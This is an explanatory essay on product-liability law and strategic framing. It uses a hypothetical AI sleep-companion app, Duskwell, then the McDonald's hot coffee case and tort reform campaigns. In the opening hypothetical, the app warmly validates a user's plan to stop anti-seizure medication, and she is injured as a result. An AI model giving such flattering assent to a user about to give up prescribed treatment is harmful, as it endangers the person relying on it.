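# How early claims of harm from AI products can be discredited, and what evidence withstands it

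## What a harm claim must prove and how framing can change its meaning

A product harm claim is a demand for money by someone who says a product injured them. In the United States, most of these claims fall under tort law, which covers wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which an injured person can sue for money. American courts have only recently begun to hear such claims about AI chatbots and the general-purpose models behind them. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the current suits the first major batch.

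An early claim about a new product is one made before there is settled science, a body of court decisions or access to the maker's records. Some early claims have turned out to be right and others wrong. Either way, the public tends to form a view well before a court does, and people with a stake in the outcome try to shape that view. The lawsuit over McDonald's hot coffee is the usual American example, and business groups have run organised campaigns about lawsuits in general.

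An invented case makes the legal steps easier to follow. Nora Vance, a 46-year-old bookkeeper with epilepsy, pays for Duskwell, an AI companion app for people who sleep badly. Over eleven weeks she talks with it most nights, often past three in the morning. She complains about the side effects of her anti-seizure pills, and on four nights she writes that she wants to stop taking them. The app's replies are warm, and one reads, "Nobody knows your body better than you do." She stops taking the pills, and nine days later she has a seizure in her kitchen, falls and breaks her hip. It will also matter that she tapped past a notice that Duskwell does not give medical advice on the day she installed it, and that two years earlier, before she had heard of Duskwell, she quit the same pills for a month on her own.

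### Duty and defect

Vance's lawyers would probably sue for negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm, and under products liability law, the part of tort law that covers defective goods. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, lists four elements of negligence: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the plaintiff suffered injuries or damages. The duty itself is easy to establish. According to the legal publication Lawfare, AI developers owe reasonable care to everyone whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, although a contract can sometimes limit that duty. The duty is narrower for purely emotional harm, so Vance's claim is stronger with a broken hip than it would be with distress alone. The scope of the duty is less settled. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In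 Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) lists as a core open issue whether a chatbot provider must identify likely misuse.

In a products liability case, according to the US Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold a product that was defective in its manufacture or design, or that should have carried different warnings or instructions, and that the defect caused the injury. A plaintiff suing over software first has to establish that it counts as a product, because many courts used to confine this law to tangible things and treated programs as services or as the expression of ideas. Some courts now accept mass-marketed software as a product where the harm comes from design features under the developer's control. Vance's lawyers would therefore base their claim on a missing feature,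 such as a safeguard that responds when a user says she is giving up a prescribed drug. It would be riskier to base the claim on the sentence about knowing her own body.

The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes two tests courts have used to decide whether a design is defective. Under the older consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Most states have moved to the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if the safety benefits of changing it outweigh the drawbacks, including expense and lost usefulness. For Duskwell, that means weighing the injuries a medication safeguard would prevent against the engineering expense, false alarms and stilted conversations it would bring.

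A warning claim depends on whether the warning was adequate. Courts consider how severe the danger is, how likely foreseeable users are to notice the warning, the warning's form and intensity, and the cost of improving it. A single screen shown on the first day, weeks before the conversation at issue, does poorly on the second factor.

Lawyers often plead such claims under "strict liability", meaning liability without proof of carelessness. The 2014 overview by the Congressional Research Service explains that many courts apply truly strict rules only to manufacturing flaws and judge designs and warnings by something close to the negligence standard. A plaintiff must also show that she used the product in a reasonable or foreseeable way. Foreseeable use can include misuse that goes against the instructions, if the maker should have expected it and designed for it. Talking to a sleep companion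 about pills goes against the notice, but a company that sells to sleepless people at three in the morning could still have foreseen it.

### Causation

*Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, divides proof of cause into general and specific causation. General causation means that the product can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation means that it caused this person's injury. Doctors already know that stopping anti-seizure medicine can bring on seizures, so the general question in Vance's case is whether conversations with an app like Duskwell can lead people to quit a drug they would otherwise have kept taking. The specific question is whether Vance would have quit that month without the app.

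Under the usual "but-for" test, a defendant's act did not cause a harm that would have happened anyway. Gold, Green and Sanders (2016), in *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation*, stress that the act must be a cause but need not be the only one. Vance's epilepsy and her dislike of the side effects were also necessary to what happened, but neither clears the company of responsibility. Her earlier month without pills is a greater threat to her claim because it points to what Gold and colleagues call a competing cause, a different set of conditions that could have produced the same result.

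They illustrate the difficulty with a passenger whose car hits a tree. If he climbs out with a broken arm, nobody doubts the cause. If he later develops lung cancer, an inquiry into the cause may be inconclusive, because the disease has several known causes, takes decades to appear and is less well understood than a fracture. Vance's hip is like the broken arm. Her decision to stop the pills is closer to the cancer, because it formed over weeks, under several influences, by a process nobody could observe.

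*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains to judges that epidemiology, the study of disease across populations, addresses general causation (whether an exposure can cause a harm) but cannot by itself establish what happened to one individual. Most epidemiology is also observational, because ethics rules out deliberately exposing people to a suspected hazard. An experiment that encouraged people with epilepsy to talk themselves out of their medication, for example, would not be approved. Researchers instead compare groups whose exposure they did not control, as described in *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (National Academies, 2025).

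In civil court, a plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) calls this standard the "preponderance of the evidence". It is lower than many people assume, and a jury could have real doubts about Vance's case and still properly find for her.

### Money and fault

If Vance wins, damages cover her medical bills, lost earnings, disability and pain. Defence lawyers have good reason to focus on what the user did, because comparative fault reduces an award by the injured person's share of the blame. If the jury sets damages at $800,000 and puts 30 percent of the blame on Vance for quitting a prescribed drug without calling her doctor, she receives $560,000. At 55 percent, she would get $360,000 in some states and nothing in many others, which award nothing to a plaintiff whose share passes half.

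Punitive damages are money awarded to punish the defendant, beyond compensation for the loss, and courts reserve them for outrageous conduct. An ordinary design mistake would not qualify. Vance might have a case for them if messages showed that Duskwell's managers had discussed earlier users who quit their medication, and had decided to leave the replies unchanged because their warmth kept subscribers paying. When she files, Vance cannot know whether such messages exist.

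### From complaint to outcome

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which lists allegations. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss it, and the judge then decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would make a valid claim. The phrase "allowed the case to proceed" in news reports refers to this ruling. As Rinkerman points out, the ruling does not determine that the alleged facts are true.

In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over documents and data. Vance's lawyers would ask for Duskwell's chat logs, safety tests and complaints from other users. The company would ask for her medical history and find the month two years ago. The two sides can settle at any point, in which case the company pays an agreed sum and the case ends. Settlements rarely include an admission and often include a promise not to discuss the case, so neither later claimants nor the company's defenders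 have a finding to cite.

If several hundred other users sue in federal courts around the country, a panel of judges can send the cases to one judge as multidistrict litigation. This lets the cases share discovery and other preliminary work before they return to their home courts for trial (Beisner, Miller and colleagues, 2020). Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which takes a side in the debate over such suits, Beisner and colleagues object that many judges now go beyond that role. A growing number hold "bellwether" trials, in which a sample of cases serves as a test of the rest. The term comes from the belled sheep that leads a flock (JD Supra, *MDLs and Bellwether Trials*). *Bellwether Trials in MDL Proceedings* (Whitney, 2019), a guide for federal judges, treats these trials as an optional tool that does not suit every proceeding. The verdicts are mostly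 useful because both sides learn from them how juries judge the evidence, and so what the remaining claims might be worth.

Many of these rules are politically contested. Tort reform refers to legal changes that limit who can sue for injury or how much they can recover, and to the campaigns for those changes. Many states have passed such laws since the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers and their insurers have backed them because they consider many judgments unwarranted or excessive, and have asked for one national law in place of fifty. Consumer advocates and plaintiffs answer that strong liability compensates injured people and gives companies a reason to build safer products. The evidence has never wholly favored one side. A federal task force reported in 1977 that products liability costs had risen dramatically, and it partly blamed insurers for setting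 premiums irrationally.

### Framing

Outside the courtroom, people hear a short account and judge it as a whole instead of working through these elements one at a time, so whoever chooses what the account includes has great influence over their judgment. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) provides the standard definition in communication research. A speaker frames a subject by selecting some parts of it and making them salient, or easier for an audience to notice or remember, to promote one view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Leaving out other parts can affect the audience's judgment just as much.

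Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option. The researchers then described the same programmes by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this equally accurate description, only 22 percent chose the certain option.

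Strategic framing uses this effect deliberately. The speaker chooses which facts and causes to stress so that an audience judges a claim in a way that serves the speaker. Duskwell's spokesman might say that a woman who had stopped her medication once before chose to stop it again, despite a clear notice that the app does not give medical advice, and later fell at home. He might add that six million people use Duskwell, that hers is the only lawsuit, and that her lawyers want $5 million.

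Each sentence is true, but together they reframe the case in four ways that recur in disputes over injury: the injury is trivial, the injured person is to blame, the claimant or lawyer wants money, and the case is an isolated accident. The spokesman calls the broken hip a fall and leaves out the four nights of conversation. "The only lawsuit" also sounds like "the only injury", which is a different claim, and the spokesman may not know whether it is true.

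Vance's lawyer can also frame the facts selectively, and might say: "A company sold a sick woman a friend for the small hours. When she wrote that she wanted to stop her pills, its product replied that nobody knew her body better than she did. Within ten days of stopping, she was on an operating table." This account is also true, but it omits the notice and the earlier month.

A liar asserts something he believes is false, and a document can expose him. But checking a frame sentence by sentence finds no false statements, so the useful test is to restore the missing facts and see whether a fair listener's judgment changes. Ordinary news reporting does not reliably do this. Entman argues that journalists can follow the rules of objectivity and still pass on one side's dominant frame, because a few scattered opposing facts do not amount to a rival interpretation.

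Strategic framing also differs from a legal defence in its setting, although the two may use the same material. In court, Vance's earlier month without pills is legitimate evidence on specific causation, and her disregard of the notice legitimately bears on comparative fault. Gold and colleagues give the example of a person known for clumsiness who falls on an unlit staircase. Blaming the darkness would border on speculation because the person is known to be clumsy. At trial, however, Vance can answer, her lawyers can cross-examine, the judge can exclude what is irrelevant, and the jurors must express blame as a percentage. A press statement has none of these checks, so 30 percent at fault easily becomes "her own fault".

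Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because audiences bring their own beliefs to the text.

### Why early claims are exposed

All of this applies to any lawsuit, but Vance lacks the decades of research and earlier verdicts that a claimant with an old, well-studied kind of injury can cite. The Congressional Research Service found in August 2026 that suits over health-related AI were generally in early phases and had produced no findings on the merits. While cases are few, nobody can easily disprove the suggestion that hers is a freak event. Other users may have been harmed without suing or without connecting the harm to the app, or there may be no others.

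A lack of research can also make a claim ambiguous. "There is no evidence that Duskwell causes people to stop their medication" would be true whether researchers had looked hard and found nothing or no one had looked. A listener cannot tell which is meant, and when a product is two years old, normally no one has looked.

The defendant holds much of the evidence that could fill the gap. Duskwell's logs might show that users who confided in the app stopped taking their pills at an unusually high rate. They might also show that the app urged a call to the doctor in nearly every such conversation, and that Vance's was an exception. But a company has no study to hand over in discovery if it never ran one. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own systems, and that the prospect of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing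 those risks.

A complaint is normally public the day a lawyer files it. The lawyer wrote it to persuade, and the company may reply within hours. Discovery can take years, and a settlement may keep its results permanently secret. So for most of the life of an early claim, the public has only an allegation and a press statement.

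## The hot coffee case in court and in the news

Stella Liebeck's suit against McDonald's got much further than most injury claims. Company records came out in open court, and a jury weighed seven days of evidence. The science was also simpler than in most early claims, since nobody disputed that hot coffee burns skin. Her case still became the standard American example of a frivolous lawsuit, largely among people who had heard almost none of the evidence.

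### The burn and the $800 offer

On February 27, 1992, Liebeck, a 79-year-old who had recently retired from a department store, bought a 49-cent cup of coffee at a McDonald's drive-through in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Her grandson, who was driving, parked so that she could add cream and sugar. *Are Lawyers Burning America?*, a *Newsweek* report (Press, Carroll and Waldman, 1995), describes a car with a slanted dashboard and no cup holder. Liebeck put the cup between her knees and tugged at the lid, and the coffee poured into her lap. Her sweatpants soaked it up and held it against her skin.

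Liebeck suffered burns over 16 percent of her body, according to her daughter in Retro Report's *Taking the Lid Off the McDonald's Coffee Case*, a short documentary about the news coverage. The burns on about 6 percent of her body were third-degree, meaning they went through the full thickness of the skin. She spent a week in hospital and about three weeks recovering at a daughter's home, then went back for skin grafts. Her weight fell by 20 pounds, to 83.

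That August she wrote to McDonald's, asking the company to lower the temperature of its coffee and cover her costs. Accounts differ on how much she wanted. The usual figure, $20,000 for medical expenses, appears in *Misleading Anecdotes About Lawsuits*, a fact sheet from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes limits on injury suits. Press and colleagues give a lower figure of about $2,000 in out-of-pocket expenses, plus the lost wages of the daughter who nursed her. In *The McDonald's Coffee Lawsuit*, an article for practising lawyers, Cain puts her medical bills at about $11,000 and says that before suing she asked for $90,000, including pain and suffering. These may be separate requests from different stages of the dispute. The sources agree that the company offered $800.

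Liebeck had never sued anyone. Her family found Reed Morgan, a Houston lawyer who had already settled a case for $27,500 for a woman with third-degree burns from McDonald's coffee. He filed suit in 1993. As the trial approached, he offered to drop the case for $300,000 and would have taken half that, according to *A Matter of Degree*, a front-page *Wall Street Journal* report (Gerlin, 1994). A mediator, a retired judge, recommended $225,000. McDonald's declined to settle.

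### What the jurors heard

McDonald's operations manual told restaurants to brew coffee at 195 to 205°F and hold it at 180 to 190°F. The company's own law firm had sent a law student around Albuquerque with a thermometer, and he found no other restaurant whose coffee was within about 20 degrees of that. Morgan also had a survey from his earlier case, covering 20 McDonald's restaurants and 18 others. McDonald's accounted for nine of the twelve hottest readings, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because more than half of the restaurants were McDonald's, so about six of the twelve would have been McDonald's by chance.

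The experts then disagreed on the but-for question of whether cooler coffee would have burned Liebeck just as badly. A scientist for McDonald's testified that any coffee above 130°F could produce third-degree burns. Liebeck's medical expert answered that the important factor was how long a burn took. By his figures, a third-degree burn takes less than three seconds at 190°F, 12 to 15 seconds at 180°F and about 20 seconds at 160°F. A few more seconds might let a person get out of wet clothes.

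McDonald's documents listed at least 700 reports of coffee burns, from mild to third-degree, over the previous decade. The company had paid more than $500,000 to settle scalding claims. Christopher Appleton, a quality assurance manager, testified that the company knew its coffee sometimes caused serious burns, had not consulted burn experts and did not plan to change anything. In the trial testimony that Cain reproduces, Morgan asked Appleton how many customers would have to be burned before he wanted a specialist's advice. "No, I don't have a number in mind," he replied. He also conceded that the company had no good measure of how severe the reported burns were.

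P. Robert Knaff, a safety consultant for the defence, said the 700 reports amounted to about one for every 24 million cups sold, and called that rate "basically trivially different from zero". Several jurors later said that his testimony had hurt McDonald's. One of them, Betty Farnham, thought the suit frivolous when the trial began but ended up arguing for a total award of $9.6 million. The foreman, Jerry Goens, had wondered at the start why a coffee spill needed a jury.

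### The award, step by step

The jurors valued Liebeck's losses at $200,000. They found her 20 percent at fault for spilling the coffee, so comparative fault reduced that amount to $160,000.

For punitive damages, Morgan had suggested one or two days of the company's coffee sales, which he estimated at $1.35 million a day. His estimate is consistent with sales of a billion cups a year at 49 cents each, or about $1.34 million a day. The jury chose two days, or $2.7 million. Adding the $160,000 brought the total to $2.86 million, which newspapers rounded to $2.9 million.

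A month later Judge Robert Scott cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory sum, or $480,000, for a total award of $640,000. Abnormal Use's *The McDonald's Hot Coffee Case* (2014) explains that Liebeck had to accept the lower figure or go through a new trial. But Scott, a self-described conservative Republican, told *Newsweek* that the case was "not a runaway". He ruled that some punishment was appropriate because McDonald's had known of the danger and made no serious effort to warn customers.

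The two sides settled late in 1994 for a secret amount. A source familiar with the case told Retro Report that it was under $500,000, which would be less than a fifth of the sum in the headlines.

### How the story shrank

The *Albuquerque Journal* covered the verdict in 697 words. The Associated Press version, which went to newspapers around the world, had 349, and some large city papers cut the story to as few as 48. John Llewellyn, a communication scholar who gave these counts to Retro Report, said that "woman, coffee, millions" sounds like a rip-off. A 48-word report can mention the spill and the award, but it has little room for the skin grafts, earlier complaints or testimony of company witnesses.

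The fullest research on the coverage is by the political scientists William Haltom and Michael McCann, in *Java Jive* (2001), written with Anne Bloom, and *Distorting the Law* (2004). According to a University of Washington summary of the book, almost every newspaper story left out evidence that had made the award seem sensible to the jurors. Most omitted how fast hot liquid burns through skin, how severe Liebeck's burns were, the 700 earlier complaints and the legal principles at stake. Most also implied that she had opened the cup while driving. Haltom and McCann found that the verdict got extensive front-page coverage, but only about half the newspapers reported that the judge later reduced the award, so readers of the others had no reason to doubt that she had collected $2.9 million.

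The book also examines 2,347 stories about lawsuits from five national newspapers in the 1980s and 1990s. Those papers reported more than three times as many wins for plaintiffs as for defendants, although plaintiffs win fewer than half of tort cases. *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* (1999) similarly found almost no articles on any of 259 verdicts in favour of car makers. Haltom and McCann interviewed more than two dozen journalists and learned that reporters seldom have access to the records or time to attend trials, so they rely on interviews with the parties. The researchers call the result a "tort tale", a short moral story about a lawsuit that leaves out most of the case.

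The errors grew as the story moved from news into commentary. On the evening of the verdict coverage, NBC's Jane Pauley told viewers that Liebeck had held the cup "between her legs while driving". The columnist George Will described her as driving down the street, and a writer for a restaurant trade paper also said she was the driver. In September 1994, Representative John Kasich told the House of Representatives that a lady had sued and won over coffee she had bought five minutes earlier.

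By the time comedians took up the case, the injury had mostly dropped out of the story. Jay Leno joked that Liebeck's next claim was for a nose broken on a salad bar's sneeze guard. In a 1995 episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, a character sues over spilled coffee although a single application of balm heals his burns. These versions made the injury trivial, blamed Liebeck for it and gave her a money motive. They didn't present the burn as a rare accident, as McDonald's wanted, because commentators wanted the lawsuit to seem typical of American courts.

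News coverage also left out the jury's division of fault. Liebeck did spill the coffee on herself, but the jurors had already accounted for that by assigning her 20 percent of the fault. News reports seem to handle shared blame badly in general. In *Framing the Food Fights* (2004), McCann and Haltom coded newspaper articles about lawsuits that blamed fast food companies for obesity. They counted the theme that consumers are responsible for what they eat 315 times, and the theme that both parties share responsibility 20 times.

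It is less clear how far business groups drove this. Haltom and McCann partly blame a skilled publicity campaign by corporations and insurers. A writer at Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, replies that the case caught tort reform groups "flat-footed" and that talk shows had made it famous before those groups did much with it. The dates partly support him, since two weeks after the trial Gerlin was already describing furious radio hosts and polls showing a large majority outraged by the verdict. The American Tort Reform Association later bought radio advertisements about Liebeck, but most Americans already believed the story they repeated.

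### The case for McDonald's

McDonald's had better arguments than the jokes suggest. The cup carried a label reading "Caution: Contents Hot", and any adult knows that hot coffee can burn. Coffee consultants and industry groups recommended the high temperature to extract the full flavour, and regular customers told the company's focus groups that morning coffee had to be hot above all else. A spokesman for the National Coffee Association said that McDonald's coffee met industry standards. In her closing argument, the defence lawyer Tracy McGee asked the jurors how far they wanted society to go in restricting "what most of us enjoy and accept".

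On this view, Liebeck's injury was terrible luck, and McDonald's was no more to blame than a knife maker is for a cut finger. She chose to hold the cup between her knees, and she stayed in her seat after the spill. The company also argued that her age had made the burns worse, because older skin is thinner.

The strongest support for this position is the low complaint rate. Knaff's figure of one report per 24 million cups implies sales of about 17 billion cups over the decade. If McDonald's sold a billion a year, as Gerlin reports, the rate was closer to one in 14 million. Both rates are tiny, and a company that sells a billion of anything a year will hurt somebody. The settlements came to about 0.005 cents per cup. If a complaint rate this low proved a defect, many useful products would count as defective.

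Farnham answered that each statistic was "somebody badly burned". That explains her anger, but it does not settle whether the coffee was too hot, because the same could be said of injuries from any product. There are stronger objections to the rate itself. It counts only the 700 people who complained to McDonald's, and someone who blamed herself for a spill would have had little reason to complain. It also divides by all cups sold, most of which never spill, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous the coffee is once it lands on someone. To judge the temperature, one would want to know how many spills caused severe burns and how many of those burns would have been milder at 160°F, which McDonald's had not tried to find out.

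The 700 reports were also used at trial to show that the company knew about the risk. A low rate is a weaker answer on that point, though still a partial one, since a manager can know about a risk and sincerely judge it too small to act on. But Appleton had made that judgment without knowing how badly the customers were hurt, and this probably damaged the defence more than the number of reports did.

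### Other courts and other coffee

Most American judges who considered similar suits sided with the sellers. The best-known opinion is a federal appeals court's decision in *McMahon v. Bunn-O-Matic Corp* (Easterbrook, 1998). Angelina McMahon was pouring coffee into a smaller cup for her husband while he drove when it spilled into her lap, causing second- and third-degree burns. The couple sued the manufacturer of the coffee maker, which held coffee at 179°F. Judge Frank Easterbrook ruled against her, although he thought she had been badly hurt and, as far as he could see, "without fault on her part".

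He gave several reasons. The McMahons admitted that they liked their coffee hot and knew it could burn. A warning detailed enough to explain the odds and severity of burns would be too long for anyone to read at a checkout. The American standard for home coffee makers called for a holding temperature of at least 170°F, so 179°F was not unusual. (The standard also casts doubt on the University of Washington summary's figure that McDonald's served coffee nearly 45 degrees hotter than normal home brew.) Finally, some of the compounds that give coffee its flavour evaporate at 150 to 160°F, so a pot has to start hotter than that for the coffee to taste its best when someone drinks it.

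Easterbrook listed five other suits that judges had ended without a trial and one published exception, *Nadel v. Burger King*. In *Nadel*, an Ohio court let the claim go forward because Ohio law allowed recovery under the consumer expectations test, and reasonable jurors could disagree about whether people expect burns that serious. Liebeck's case produced no published opinion, so it set no precedent for later courts.

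The *McMahon* ruling is a serious objection to the idea that hot coffee is defective in itself. It is less damaging to Liebeck's verdict, because much of the ruling rests on gaps in the McMahons' evidence. Easterbrook complained that the record did not show whether severe burns were frequent or rare, and that neither side had offered evidence on the temperatures other sellers used. Liebeck's jurors had imperfect evidence on both subjects. The McMahons had also sued a machine maker, which had no drive-through customers and no file of complaints in the record. A reader can agree with Easterbrook about coffee in general and still think Liebeck's suit was far from frivolous.

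In 2002 a British court rejected claims against McDonald's by 36 people, most of them children, who had been scalded by hot drinks. Some had needed skin grafts. In nearly every case a lidded cup had fallen over and the lid had come off, according to the law firm CMS in *Recent case on the supply of hot drinks*. The claimants argued that McDonald's served drinks too hot, at 75 to 95°C (167 to 203°F), in inadequate cups and without a warning. Mr Justice Field held that customers already knew the danger and that the public would not accept drinks cool enough to avoid scalding, as Hickman (2002) reported in *Scalding victims lose fight to sue McDonald's*.

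Overlawyered's *British hot coffee* (2006) highlights another part of the ruling, which put the time for a full-thickness burn from coffee at 65°C (about 149°F) at two seconds. That would make a modest reduction in temperature useless. Liebeck's expert had estimated 20 seconds at 160°F, a higher temperature. The McMahons' expert estimated 60 seconds at 140°F but only three at 179°F, while Liebeck's had estimated 12 to 15 at almost the same temperature. These figures cannot all describe the same kind of exposure. Liebeck's claim that cooler coffee would have prevented her worst injuries therefore depends heavily on which expert was right, yet people on both sides still quote one set of numbers as if the matter were settled.

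Juries still find against McDonald's over hot food. In 2023 a Florida jury awarded $800,000 to an eight-year-old girl for second-degree burns from a Chicken McNugget that had fallen onto her leg four years earlier (Coverage Opinions, *McDonald's Hit With $800K Verdict For Burn From Hot McNugget*, 2023). She was a small child in a car seat at the time and could not plausibly be called careless.

### Attempts to correct the story

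The first correction, Gerlin's article, appeared two weeks after the verdict on the front page of one of the country's largest newspapers. It covered the skin grafts, the 700 reports and the jurors' reasons. Haltom and McCann found that the faulty early versions of the story kept circulating anyway. *Newsweek* reviewed the evidence again in March 1995, while Congress was debating limits on lawsuits. Press and colleagues pointed out that the bills the House had just passed would not have changed Liebeck's result, because Judge Scott had already applied the same three-to-one formula for punitive damages.

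The best-known attempt is *Hot Coffee*, a documentary that premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2011 and aired on HBO that June. It includes the photographs and interviews with Liebeck's family, and it argues that corporations spent millions distorting cases like hers to win support for tort reform. Its director, Susan Saladoff, had represented plaintiffs in medical malpractice cases for more than 25 years. She had her own side to argue and chose the film's cases to support it, though that does not make her facts wrong. One case concerned a woman who said that co-workers had raped her and that her employment contract kept her out of court. She later got her trial, and the jury found against her. A rival documentary, *InJustice*, focuses on plaintiffs' lawyers who manipulated the system for money. Abnormal Use's *Film Review* concludes that each film advances an agenda.

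Some of the corrections contain errors, usually in Liebeck's favour. The Center for Justice & Democracy says she had third-degree burns over 16 percent of her body, but that figure covers all her burns. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Golden Arches Coffee Myth* says the coffee she opened was at 195 to 200 degrees, which is the brewing temperature. Cain writes that she had only two or three seconds before third-degree burns set in, but Liebeck's own expert gave that time for coffee at 190°F, the top of the holding range. Good sources were also hard to get. The consumer group Public Citizen (1999) said it had relied mainly on newspapers for its account because the settlement was private and few court documents were public.

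Critics can easily attack mistakes like these. Overlawyered's *Urban legends and Stella Liebeck and the McDonald's coffee case* (2005) argues that the real urban legend is the belief that Liebeck's case had any legitimacy. The blog's author would apparently have accepted the more modest defence that nobody should judge the tort system by an occasional outlier.

Even the case's effect on coffee temperature is uncertain. A local reporter measured the coffee at 158°F at the same restaurant the day after the verdict. Retro Report says that franchise handbooks now call for coffee ten degrees cooler than before, while Cain cites sources that give a range of 175 to 195°F, close to the old range.

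There is little direct evidence that any of the retellings changed public opinion. Retro Report's video, which the *New York Times* published in 2013, drew more than a million views within a month, but views measure interest, and nobody seems to have polled viewers before and after. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Correcting the Record Is No Easy Task* found people still confused about the case more than twenty years on. Lawyers have continued to treat the popular version as able to influence juries. In 2011 the Utah Supreme Court ordered a new trial in an unrelated injury case because it was concerned that a defence lawyer had swayed the jury by comparing the case to Liebeck's. Trial lawyers around the country also ask potential jurors what they think of her.

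The jurors are the people who demonstrably changed their minds. Several told reporters that they had arrived annoyed or insulted at having to hear a case about spilled coffee, but all twelve found McDonald's liable. Over seven days they heard both sides' witnesses and saw photographs of the burns, far more time and evidence than a newspaper reader or even a film audience gets.

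## The argument that publicity campaigns discredit valid claims

Several scholars argue that business groups helped create the scepticism that Liebeck's jurors brought to court. They say companies that expect lawsuits have spent decades teaching Americans to distrust people who sue, so people doubt even a claimant with a good case before looking at her evidence.

In Haltom and McCann's version of this argument, campaigns by interest groups are one of three influences on public beliefs about lawsuits. The others are news routines that favour short personal dramas and a culture that prizes individual responsibility. The campaigns offered stories that reporters found easy to write and that many readers were already inclined to believe, so Haltom and McCann do not think that anyone brainwashed the public.

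In *An Oil Strike in Hell*, the law professor Marc Galanter uses the term "jaundiced view" for the resulting beliefs that Americans sue over anything, that juries hand fortunes to undeserving people, and that the economy suffers for it. He treats many of the supporting stories as legends in the folklorist's sense, stories that people pass on as true, in several versions, without checking them. In the twentieth century the law gave remedies to injured workers, consumers and others whom it had largely excluded. Galanter thinks elites' unease about this expansion combined with the interests of the organisations that had to pay.

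The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), and the epidemiologist David Michaels, in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), argue that industries have also repeatedly promoted doubt about scientific research into the harm they cause. An early claimant is vulnerable to both this doubt and publicity campaigns, because she needs research on causation as well as people willing to listen.

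The argument holds only if companies organised these campaigns and at least some of the claims they ridiculed were valid.

### Insurers, associations and local groups

The advertising goes back at least to 1953, when the American-Associated Insurance Companies ran a series in *Life* and the *Saturday Evening Post*. *The Rule of Law is Fragile* (Daniels and Martin, 2025) describes one advertisement showing a startled woman at a grocery checkout under the title "Me? I'm Paying for Excessive Jury Awards?" The insurers asked readers to remember, when they next served on a jury, that generosity with an insurer's money raised the price of everything they bought.

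By 1979 the insurers St. Paul and Aetna had spent at least $10 million on similar print advertisements. In 1986 the Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, budgeted $6.5 million (about $18 million in 2023 money) for a campaign it expected to reach 90 percent of American adults. One of its advertisements, "The Lawsuit Crisis is Bad for Babies", showed a mother with her newborn and warned that lawsuits were driving obstetricians away. In 1988 Aetna tested a radio and newspaper campaign called "Lawsuit Abuse: Enough is Enough" in four cities. An Aetna official said the company wanted to take the battle "out of the courtroom and place it before the public".

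Engineering firms founded the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA) in 1986, and the American Medical Association joined soon after. ATRA lobbies for legislation, but it also describes strategic framing in its mission statement. It promises to change "the way people think about personal responsibility and civil litigation" and says it "redefines the victim" by showing how lawsuits raise prices and threaten the supply of products such as vaccines. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, tried to persuade journalists, academics and business leaders instead of the general public. In 1992 it predicted that any reform would come because "millions of minds have been changed".

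Local groups named Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse (CALAs) appeared across the country in the 1990s. According to Daniels and Martin, ATRA helped create and fund such groups and often largely directed them, which made a national agenda look like the work of local residents. In 1996 a Fort Worth lawyer complained about a CALA billboard on the road that many potential jurors took to the county courthouse.

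Most of the insurers' advertising was open. A company that thinks verdicts are too high may say so in a magazine under its own name, and the other side was able to reply. In 1954, for example, the president of the Texas Trial Lawyers Association spoke to a Lions Club to rebut an insurance claims manager's earlier talk there on fraudulent claims. Daniels and Martin, critics of the movement, find that such replies never came close to the campaigns in scale. Their evidence of coordination is solid, since much of it comes from the campaigners' own mission statements and trade magazines, but coordination does not by itself show anything improper.

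### What the tobacco files add

Cigarette makers took more trouble to stay out of sight. Their role emerged in the late 1990s, when lawsuits by the states forced a huge cache of company documents into the open. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet* on the subject gives document numbers, so a sceptical reader can check its claims. (It needs some checking: it dates the industry's planning conference to 1989 but cites an agenda from July 1990.)

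Five companies shared most of the cost of what the industry called its Tort Reform Project. In January 1995 Keith Teel, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, described a communications programme meant to help pass favourable laws and put plaintiffs' lawyers on the defensive. He wrote that its media activities "must not be linked to the tobacco industry". By that October the companies had spent more than $5 million on communications, nearly $3 million of it through ATRA. They paid almost $1 million more to APCO, a public relations and lobbying firm that worked with ATRA.

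Some of the money went to the local groups. For 1994 the industry set aside $100,000 for ATRA to spend on CALAs in California and another $100,000 for ten CALAs in Texas. Craig Fuller, a Philip Morris vice-president, told his superiors in 1992 that the company had "helped organize" the Louisiana group. SourceWatch's *Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse* quotes a 1993 Philip Morris budget document whose writer wanted APCO to keep setting up chapters because "grass roots agitation for tort reform helps us". According to Public Citizen, ATRA and APCO also gave the groups media training and ready-made advertisements.

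Many of these details reached the public through the Center for Justice & Democracy's *The CALA Files* (2000), which tried to identify the groups' backers. Joanne Doroshow, who co-wrote it, says in Corporate Legal Times' *Tort reform counter-attack in Louisiana* (2000) that tobacco companies paid the Louisiana group directly but usually paid groups elsewhere through Covington & Burling.

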